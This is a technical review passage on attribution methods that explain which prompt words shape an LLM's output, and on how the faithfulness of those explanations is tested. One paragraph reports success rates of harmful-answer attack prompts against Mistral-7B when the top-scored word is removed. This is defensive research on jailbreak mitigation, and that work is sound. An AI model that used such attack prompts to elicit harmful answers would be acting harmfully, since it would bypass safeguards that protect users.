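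TokenSHAP, a method from 2024, applies random sampling in the style of Shapley values to regenerated replies. It leaves out different sets of prompt tokens and compares the embedding of each new reply with that of the original. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2025), in *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses*, argue that it wastes effort on function words and that deleting words damages the grammar. Their alternative, ConceptX, scores only content words and can replace them instead of deleting them. In one replacement scheme GPT-4o mini supplies neutral words, such as "individual" for "leader", and another uses antonyms. The value of a set of words $S$ is

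$$v(S) = \cos\bigl(\text{Emb}(f(S)),\ \text{Emb}(t)\bigr)$$

where $f(S)$ is the reply when only the content words in $S$ keep their original form, Emb is an embedding model, and the cosine measures how similar the two embeddings are. The target $t$ is normally the original reply, but it can also be another text or a single word such as "harmful". A word's score is the average similarity over the sampled sets that contain it minus the average over those that don't.

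With the smallest permitted sample, each set leaves out just one word. If $s_i$ is the similarity without word $i$, $n$ the number of words and $\Sigma$ the sum of all $n$ similarities, the score is

$$\phi_i = \frac{\Sigma - s_i}{n-1} - s_i = \frac{\Sigma - n s_i}{n-1}$$

This falls as $s_i$ rises, so it ranks the words in the same order as ordinary ablation. Only larger samples can reveal effects that depend on several words.

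Amara and colleagues tested ConceptX on 1,000 short instructions with three models. They kept only the highest-scoring words of each instruction, generated a reply and compared it with the original. ConceptX matched or beat TokenSHAP, and was clearly better once they kept more than half of the words. They suggest that by then ConceptX has kept all the content words, while TokenSHAP is still missing some.

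They also wrote 240 instructions that included "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and were likely to bring out stereotypes. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second more than half of the time, compared with less than 10 per cent for TokenSHAP. But "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO." has eight words, at most four of them content words. A random ranking of four words would put "woman" in the top two half of the time, so much of ConceptX's advantage may come from ranking fewer words. The shorter list cannot explain why ConceptX put the gender word first almost twice as often when the target was "woman" or "man" instead of the original reply.

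In a more practical test, Amara and colleagues deleted the top-scoring word from each of 1,113 prompts designed to make Mistral-7B-Instruct produce harmful answers. Without the deletion, 46.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded. They ran the test with two embedding models, one that represents a text with 384 numbers and a larger one that uses 768.

| Method that chose the word | Attacks that succeeded, smaller embedding model | Larger embedding model |
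|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 38.3% | 38.3% |
| TokenSHAP | 31.2% | 28.8% |
| ConceptX with deletion | 24.2% | 23.6% |
| ConceptX with neutral words | 28.1% | 28.0% |
| ConceptX with neutral words and "harmful" as the target | 31.5% | 26.2% |

Asking GPT-4o mini to name the most harmful word did slightly better, at 23.3 per cent, and took one question per prompt. Leaving out function words can also be a disadvantage. When Amara and colleagues tried to change the sentiment of film reviews, TokenSHAP worked better than ConceptX for Gemma-3-4B. They attribute this to function words such as "not" and "without".

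The table shows that the explanation now depends partly on the embedding model, which rescoring doesn't use. For the "harmful" target, the embedding model changed the result by more than five percentage points. If it places "The drug is safe" and "The drug is not safe" close together, a word that reverses the answer will get a low score. A test of mutual implication, like the one semantic entropy uses to group answers, should detect the reversal, but it depends on another model that can also make mistakes.

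### What supported the text, and what would the model have written?

Rescoring the original response with parts of the prompt removed shows how much those parts supported it, while regenerating shows what the model would have written without them. Removing a part can make the original response much less likely but still lead to a similar new one, or it can barely change the original's probability but lead to a different response.

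Suppose the model answers "The capital is Paris", but would answer "Paris" if the word "please" were deleted from the prompt. Deleting "please" might greatly lower the log-probability of the original answer, even though the new answer means the same. A small change in log-probability can also accompany a reversed answer. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.51 and "No" has 0.49, and deleting a word swaps these probabilities. The log-probability of "Yes" falls by only 0.04, but greedy decoding now produces "No". Regenerating the response with greedy decoding can therefore turn a tiny change in probability into a completely different reply, or hide a large change that leaves the top token the same.

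Sampling adds another difficulty because two replies to the same prompt can differ by chance. One solution is to generate many replies to each version of the prompt and compare the averages. Another is to hold the randomness fixed. A program can sample from a softmax by adding a separate random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the highest total. It can then save those numbers and reuse them with the altered prompt.

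Suppose "Yes" has a logit of 1.0 and "No" has 0.5, and the random numbers added to them are −0.2 and 0.6. The totals are 0.8 and 1.1, so the model replies "No". Deleting a word from the prompt lowers the logit of "No" to 0.1. With the same random numbers, its total falls to 0.7 and the model replies "Yes". If these are the only two tokens, the deletion lowers the probability of "No" from 0.38 to 0.29, so about 23 per cent of the users who received "No" would have received "Yes" without that word. With fresh random numbers, 71 per cent of them would receive "Yes", but mostly by chance, since 62 per cent would receive it even with the original prompt.

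Many users want to know whether their own reply would have been different, and this kind of comparison lets them find out. The result depends on how the program samples. With three or more tokens to choose from, another procedure with identical probabilities can lead to a different alternative reply. If nobody saved the random numbers, the program has to draw new ones that are consistent with the tokens it originally picked.

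### Explaining the distribution

A target that covers the whole next-token distribution doesn't depend on a random draw. Explaining the distribution's entropy, for example, shows which words make the model more or less certain. But if deleting a word changes the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.10 and 0.90, the entropy stays at 0.33, so the word gets a score of zero even though it reversed the answer. Measuring the distance between the old and new distributions would detect the reversal, as would scoring each of the $K$ most probable tokens separately. GiLOT, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues mention as related work, measures how the distribution over all possible outputs changes, but it doesn't explain why the model wrote a particular reply.

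Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use the model's distribution for a different purpose, to decide what should replace a word of the prompt. They compare the probability of the reply $r$ given the full prompt $p$ with its probability when the token at position $\mu$ is unknown:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{q} B(q)\, P(r \mid p_{\mu \to q})}$$

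The sum runs over every token $q$ in the vocabulary, and $p_{\mu \to q}$ is the prompt with $q$ at that position. The weight $B(q)$ is the probability of $q$ given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so this weight comes from Bayes' rule. It is proportional to the probability of $q$ given the earlier words, times the probability of the later words given the earlier words and $q$.

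For "The capital of France is", suppose the weights are 0.50 for "France", 0.30 for "Italy" and 0.20 for "Spain", and the probability of "Paris" is 0.60 with "France" and 0.01 with either of the other two. The denominator is the weighted average of these probabilities, 0.305, so "France" scores ln(0.60/0.305) ≈ 0.68. If "Italy" were the only replacement, the log-probability of "Paris" would fall by ln(0.60/0.01) ≈ 4.09.

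The score is so much smaller because the average includes the original word. The denominator is at least $B(p_\mu)\,P(r \mid p)$, which means that

$$A_\mu \le -\log B(p_\mu)$$

If the rest of the prompt makes a token 99 per cent certain, that token can therefore score at most 0.01. The second half of "Himalayas" would score almost nothing, even if the reply depended heavily on the mountains. Shilpika and colleagues also compute the entropy of the weights at each position, which helps identify such tokens.

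Shilpika and colleagues' method removes the need to choose a baseline and gives plausible replacements more weight than absurd ones. It requires a model that reports probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Direct calculation would be very slow, because with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt would need about four million runs. A practical program would have to skip the unlikely replacements. They evaluated eight models but used only seven prompts, so there is little evidence yet on how the scores behave in general.

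### Influence that passes through the reply

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, so keeping the generated text fixed can hide even more than it did in the translation example. A model asked how many pens are in 12 boxes of 8 might write "12 × 8 = 96" and then answer "96". With the reasoning fixed, the "12" in the question gets a score close to zero, even though the reasoning, and therefore the answer, depends on it.

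Cohen-Wang and colleagues study part of this chain under the name "thought attribution". They treat the sentences of the reasoning and any document in the prompt as sources, and score their effect on the final answer. With a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, AT2 again predicted the effects of ablations about as well as the much slower linear method. Such scores can show which step the answer relied on, but not where that step came from, because the reasoning stays fixed.

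To trace the influence back to the prompt, one can explain the reasoning as well and link the results in a graph. Suppose a reasoning sentence receives 80 per cent of the credit for an answer and the question receives the other 20. If a document receives 75 per cent of the credit for that sentence and the question receives 25 per cent, the document's share of the answer is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. The question's share is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40. CAGE, the method in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, uses a graph to follow influence through the generated text.

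Multiplying shares in this way assumes that whatever shaped a sentence also shaped its effect on the answer. This assumption can fail, for example when a document determined most of a sentence's wording but the answer used only a number that the sentence took from the question. Smaller units, such as single tokens, reduce this problem but make the graph larger.

Rescoring the reasoning and the answer together is another way to include indirect effects. With $r$ for the reasoning and $a$ for the answer,

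$$\log P(r, a \mid x) = \log P(r \mid x) + \log P(a \mid x, r)$$

But if the reasoning has 2,000 tokens and the answer five, the first term will usually dominate, and the scores will mostly explain how the model phrased its reasoning. To explain the answer whatever the reasoning, one would need its total probability:

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

There are too many possible chains of reasoning to add up, but a program can sample some and average the probability of the answer after each. Taking 50 samples for each of 20 altered prompts, at an average of 2,000 tokens per sample, requires generating two million tokens of reasoning for one explanation. Rescoring the original response would take 20 forward passes, one for each prompt.

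Resampling can also show where in a reply the answer became likely. A researcher can keep the first part of the reply, have the model finish it 100 times, and count how often it reaches the same answer, then repeat this from later points. For example, if a model gets a puzzle wrong, 15 of 100 continuations from the start might reach the same wrong answer. The number might stay near 15 until the model writes "subtract", then jump to 90. In other replies, the change may be more gradual. When it happens at a single token, an ordinary attribution for that token becomes useful again. In this example, it could use "add" as the foil and show which words of the puzzle made the model write "subtract".

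## How are these explanations tested, and what do the tests show?

An attribution method always returns scores, even when they are wrong, and for most predictions nobody knows the right scores. Researchers therefore test whether the scores are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the model relied on. They usually remove the words that an explanation ranks highest, or keep only those words, and measure how the prediction changes.

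### Removing words in order

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring word first, then the second, and so on, and records the explanation target after each step. Suppose a prompt has four words and the top token starts at a probability of 0.60. With one ranking, the probability falls to 0.20, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. With another, which leaves the decisive word until last, it falls to 0.55, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.05. The average of the five values, including the starting 0.60, is 0.20 for the first ranking and 0.40 for the second. This average is roughly the area under the deletion curve, and a smaller area means a more faithful ranking.

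An insertion test starts with an empty prompt and adds the words back, highest-scoring first. A good ranking restores the prediction early, so a larger area under the probability curve is better. Two related measures use a single cut-off. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted token's probability drops after removing the top words, and sufficiency is how much of that probability remains with only those words in the prompt.

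The same test works for a whole reply if we remove sentences and measure the probability of the original text. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* uses this test to compare CAGE, its graph method, with the same attributions without a graph. On two datasets and two models with 8 billion parameters, the graph version did better in all 40 comparisons. Nguyen adds that all such tests should remove only features that could receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same score that the method explained.

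In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ran both tests on two chat models, removing or adding 5 per cent of the tokens at a time. They recorded how often the predicted label differed from the original, so a larger area under the curve is better for deletion and a smaller one is better for insertion. The table gives averages over two sets of film reviews and one set of yes-or-no reading questions.

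| Method | Deletion, Llama 3.1 8B | Insertion, Llama 3.1 8B | Deletion, Mistral 7B | Insertion, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| ReAGent | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

Value Zeroing sets a token's representation inside the model to zero and measures the effect. Most methods clearly beat random scores on insertion but only modestly on deletion. On one set of film reviews with Llama, Integrated Gradients did slightly worse than random on deletion (0.169 against 0.177, where higher is better) but much better on insertion (0.128 against 0.172, where lower is better). A long review often repeats its verdict, so removing a few of the words that express it may leave the label unchanged, even though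 those words alone would be enough to produce it.

### SyntaxShap's three measures

Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap by keeping the top-scoring $t$ per cent of the words and hiding the rest from the model's attention. Write $x^{(n)}$ for the $n$-th of $N$ sentences, $\tilde{x}^{(n)}$ for its shortened version and $\hat{y}_k$ for the token that ranks $k$-th with the full sentence. Fidelity is the average fall in the probability of the top token:

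$$\text{Fid}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\bigl[f_{\hat{y}_1}(x^{(n)}) - f_{\hat{y}_1}(\tilde{x}^{(n)})\bigr]$$

Probability divergence adds up the falls for the top $K$ tokens, with $K = 10$ in their tests:

$$\text{div@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[f_{\hat{y}_k}(x^{(n)}) - f_{\hat{y}_k}(\tilde{x}^{(n)})\bigr]$$

The third measure is the share of the top $K$ tokens that stay in the top $K$. With $T_K$ for the set of those tokens,

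$$\text{acc@}K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{|T_K(x^{(n)}) \cap T_K(\tilde{x}^{(n)})|}{K}$$

Lower scores are better for fidelity and divergence, while a higher score is better for the overlap in top tokens. Suppose the full prompt gives "wife" a probability of 0.50, "dog" 0.20 and "job" 0.10, and the shortened one gives "dog" 0.45, "wife" 0.20, "car" 0.15 and "job" 0.05. The fidelity score is the fall in the probability of "wife", which is 0.30. With $K = 3$, the divergence is 0.30 − 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.10, and two of the top three tokens, "wife" and "dog", remain.

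The divergence is small because the gain for "dog" cancels most of the loss for "wife". Because the formula has no absolute values, it measures only how much probability the original top ten tokens lose in total. An explanation can therefore score well even if the top token changes.

The table gives the divergence over the top ten tokens when half the words are kept. Negation contains short sentences with and without a negation, Generics contains general statements, and ROCStories contains sentences from everyday stories. SyntaxShap-W is a variant that divides each word's score by its level in the grammar tree, so words near the top count for more.

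| Method | Mistral 7B, Negation | Mistral 7B, Generics | Mistral 7B, ROCStories | GPT-2, Negation | GPT-2, Generics | GPT-2, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.574 | 0.711 | 0.657 | 0.501 | 0.572 | 0.578 |
| LIME | 0.577 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.555 | 0.590 | 0.591 |
| Feature ablation | 0.594 | 0.760 | 0.705 | 0.239 | 0.257 | 0.253 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684 | 0.786 | 0.723 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 0.284 |
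| Partition (SHAP library) | 0.599 | 0.708 | 0.667 | 0.462 | 0.546 | 0.551 |
| SyntaxShap | 0.499 | 0.638 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.350 | 0.357 |
| SyntaxShap-W | 0.449 | 0.674 | 0.637 | 0.259 | 0.429 | 0.414 |

Feature ablation and sampled Shapley values were the two best methods on GPT-2 but the two worst on Mistral 7B in two of the three datasets. On Mistral, they did worse than random scores in all three. Repeating the runs with different random seeds changed the figures by less than 0.01, so chance is an unlikely cause. These methods apparently discarded words that were more useful to Mistral than the ones they kept.

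Amara and colleagues note that both methods remove tokens independently and so overlook words that belong together, but this was also true on GPT-2. Mistral may use more clues that can replace one another than GPT-2 does. Ablation gives such clues low scores, as in the Eiffel Tower example, and a test that then discards all of them at once destroys the prediction. This can't explain why sampled Shapley values did even worse, since they give credit to such clues.

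The cause may also be how the test removes words. Feature ablation replaces a word with a baseline, while the test hides it from attention, and this difference may affect the two models differently. An error in matching scores to tokens could have the same effect, although the paper gives no evidence of one. Reversing the word ranking and repeating the test would be an easy way to learn more.

SyntaxShap's lead on Mistral is also hard to interpret because the method assumes that verbs and subjects matter, and SyntaxShap-W strengthens that assumption. Half a sentence that includes its verb and subject may be a better prompt for almost any model. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that ranks words by their level in the tree without running the model. Such a baseline would show how much of the lead comes from grammar.

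### Explanations that people would not expect

Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral 7B seemed to ignore a negation, as in "A father is not a father". They expected a good explanation to give "not" a low score, since the model's prediction doesn't reflect the word. SyntaxShap ranked the negation first in more than 80 per cent of these cases. It also had the best faithfulness results on this dataset, so they conclude that faithful explanations need not match human expectations.

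The conclusion is plausible, but the expectation is doubtful. A word can change a token's probability even if the model doesn't handle the word's meaning correctly. If "father" has a probability of 0.30 after "A father is not a" and 0.05 after "A father is a" (invented figures), "not" deserves its high score, and the explanation has revealed something odd about the model. The faithfulness results cover the whole dataset of 534 sentences, so they don't establish that the scores were right in these 22. Deleting the negation from each sentence and measuring the token's probability again would show whether they were. Either way, people who judge an explanation by whether it looks sensible may reject an accurate one.

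### Passing the test with the wrong target

A deletion test that measures the probability of the top token can show that a method has found the words that affect this probability, but not that the probability was the right thing to explain. In the earlier example, "hey" raised the probability of "Yeah" but not the probability of an affirmative answer. An explanation that ranks "hey" first therefore passes a deletion test for "Yeah" but misleads anyone who wants to know why the answer was yes.

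Nguyen's rule is the right one for checking a calculation, but it explicitly takes the test's target from the explanation being tested, which limits what the test can show. ConceptX has the same problem with replies, because it uses the similarity between embeddings both to produce its scores and to judge them. Huang and Chan counted changed labels. They note that if they had measured changes in probability instead, Value Zeroing should in theory have set the upper bound, because it directly measures the effect of zeroing each feature.

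Testing the choice of target requires an outside standard. Yin and Neubig asked students to predict the model's choice. Another standard is planted or known evidence, which Zhao and Shan used in a long-range agreement test where a digression separates the clue from the prediction. They checked whether the top-ranked words for each prompt included the clue and avoided the digression. On the smallest GPT-2 model they tested, ReAGent's selection included the clue in 93 per cent of cases and avoided the digression in 71 per cent. Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a baseline, always included the clue but avoided the digression in only 59 per cent of cases. Attention rollout, which traces attention through the layers, included the clue in only 36 per cent of cases but avoided the digression in 93 per cent.

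Some predictions are poor tests of an explanation, whatever the target. In their paper on open problems, Amara and colleagues warn that if nothing in the prompt strongly influences a token, any explanation can count as faithful. Suppose a chat model opens its reply with a stock phrase whose first token has a probability of 0.995, and the probability is still 0.99 when the model sees only half of the prompt, whichever half that is. Every explanation, even a random one, then gets a fidelity of 0.005. A low figure is evidence for an explanation only if random scores give much higher figures on the same prompts.

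Memory similarly affects tests on longer replies. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests explanations of generated biographies by removing sentences and checking whether the newly generated text still implies the original. Removing them had a limited effect for every method, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. In such cases, a small change doesn't prove that the explanation identified the wrong sentences.

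### Inputs unlike real text

Broken prompts can distort these tests as well as the scores. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often removing words produces such prompts. They altered the top-ranked words in short film reviews and counted an altered review as abnormal if it was less likely than 99 per cent of the original reviews. They tested two versions of Gemma 2B, one they had fine-tuned on the task and one with general instruction training. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

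| How the words were altered | Abnormal inputs, fine-tuned model | Abnormal inputs, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| Replaced with an unknown-word marker | 0.6–1.8% | 97.3–99.8% |
| Replaced with a mask marker | 0–0.5% | 93.3–98.5% |
| Hidden from attention | 0–0.1% | 62.6–80.9% |
| Rewritten by a language model | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

Amara and colleagues removed words by hiding them from the model's attention. When they substituted random vocabulary words instead, the methods ranked in the same order. This is limited reassurance, because random words are hardly more natural than hidden ones.

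Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh propose rewriting the words instead of removing them. Their test masks the 10 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranks highest, then uses a second model, the editor, to fill the gaps with text meant to make the review support the opposite label. If the label doesn't flip, the test masks another 10 per cent, up to half of the text. The better the explanation, the fewer words the editor should have to change to flip the label. The rankings of explanation methods stayed consistent across three editors but changed considerably with the cruder replacements.

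One editor changed an average of 33.5 per cent of the tokens before the fine-tuned model's label flipped or the limit was reached, when tokens were chosen by the length of the plain gradient. The average was 35.5 per cent with ablation and 44.6 with random scores. A sampled form of SHAP (44.1 per cent) and Integrated Gradients (45.7) did no better than random. Integrated Gradients used only five steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, so its result is weak evidence of how well the method can perform. On news articles, all the methods were close to random. The test is designed for labels with a natural opposite, so applying it to an ordinary next token would require choosing a foil first.

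### How many words did the test keep?

Zhao and Shan tried to reduce the damage with softer removals. Their two measures, Soft-NS for sufficiency and Soft-NC for comprehensiveness, use the scores as probabilities. A score of 0.8 means that the sufficiency test keeps, on average, 80 per cent of the token's embedding and sets the rest to zero, while the comprehensiveness test removes 80 per cent. Both then measure the Hellinger distance between the next-token distributions $P$ and $P'$ before and after:

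$$H(P, P') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_{v}\bigl(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\bigr)^2}$$

Write $H_{\text{keep}}$ and $H_{\text{remove}}$ for the two distances and $H_0$ for the distance when all embeddings are zero. Then

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\, H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

Higher is better for both. Zhao and Shan compared ReAGent with seven other methods on six GPT and OPT models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Besides the agreement test, they used questions about the motives of characters in short stories (TellMeWhy) and the opening sentences of biographies (WikiBio). They report the logarithm of each score divided by the random score, so zero means no better than random. These are averages over the six models for some of the methods:

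| Method | Soft-NC, agreement | Soft-NC, stories | Soft-NC, biographies | Soft-NS, agreement | Soft-NS, stories | Soft-NS, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | −0.28 | 2.16 | 1.18 | 0.10 | −0.30 | 0.30 |
| LIME | 0.41 | 0.25 | 1.91 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.46 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.87 | 1.54 | 1.38 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| ReAGent | 5.40 | 4.50 | 1.98 | 1.14 | 1.02 | 1.09 |

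ReAGent led on all three tasks, but no method won in every case. On the biographies with GPT-2 XL, for example, Integrated Gradients had a Soft-NS of 3.44 and ReAGent 2.38. Results again depended heavily on the model. The average Soft-NC of Integrated Gradients was 2.4 to 3.4 on the GPT models but 0.1 to 0.3 on the OPT models.

ReAGent has a built-in advantage on Soft-NS. It keeps adjusting its scores until the model still ranks the target token in its top three after the lowest-scoring 70 per cent of the tokens are replaced. This is itself a small sufficiency test, so scores that pass it should do well.

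Huang and Chan found a more basic flaw, which is that a method can raise both results by giving words higher scores overall. Higher scores keep more of the prompt in the Soft-NS test and remove more of it in the Soft-NC test. A method that gives every word a score of 1 keeps the whole prompt for Soft-NS and removes all of it for Soft-NC. It gets a perfect 1 on Soft-NS and as high a Soft-NC as an empty input, even though it doesn't distinguish between any two words.

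On film reviews with Llama, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three gradient methods kept about 20. Random scores therefore had a higher Soft-NS, at 0.132 compared with about 0.09. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients of the next token's logit with attention. It kept 62 words and scored 0.138, so its apparent lead over the gradient methods may also be due to keeping more words.

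Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a fixed share $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 average 0.7. If $\pi$ is 0.5, then $\alpha = 2$ turns them into 0.64 and 0.36, which average 0.5 and keep their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve.

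With the correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models, as they should. No method was clearly best. Grad-ELLM had the highest average comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them the lead comes entirely from the yes-or-no reading questions. On that model's other four datasets, last-layer attention and Value Zeroing both average 0.57 and Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers Grad-ELLM uses for each dataset and model based on its results on these same measures, while most other methods ran with default settings.

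ReAGent did poorly here, as in the deletion and insertion tests, and sometimes scored below random. To save computing time, Huang and Chan limited it to 32 rounds of adjustment, but it needed between 108 and 364 on average in Zhao and Shan's experiments. So neither study gives a fair ranking of the two methods.

All the methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than about half of the prompt's information. Huang and Chan can't tell whether models simply need more context than that or whether the explanations put the most important words in the wrong order. A wrong order would mislead people who look only at the few brightest words in a heatmap.

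### Adding up correctly and ranking correctly

Completeness is another standard for an explanation. Integrated Gradients failed it on Nguyen's mixture-of-experts model because the router, which chooses sub-networks for each token, can abruptly change its choice along the integration path.

Suppose the target rises smoothly by 0.20, jumps by 0.30 when the router switches, and then rises smoothly by another 0.10. The true change is 0.60. Integrated Gradients adds up slopes, and the slopes on either side of the jump don't reflect it, so the scores sum to only 0.30. Taking more steps along the path does not recover the 0.30 from the jump.

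The same method nevertheless did well in removal tests. Its rankings beat the average of five random orders for 91 per cent of the generated tokens under deletion and 78 per cent under insertion, compared with about half expected from an uninformative ranking. The size of the completeness error correlated only weakly with these results, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

Beating a random order is a weak test. The scored features also included the generated prefix and possibly the marker at the start of the text, and removing that marker can disrupt a model. Even so, the two standards clearly measure different things. A method could satisfy completeness by assigning the whole change to the last word of every prompt, which would usually produce a terrible ranking. Scores that miss half of the change can still rank the words usefully. A developer can use such scores to decide which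 words to examine first, but not to claim that one of them accounts for 40 per cent of the prediction.
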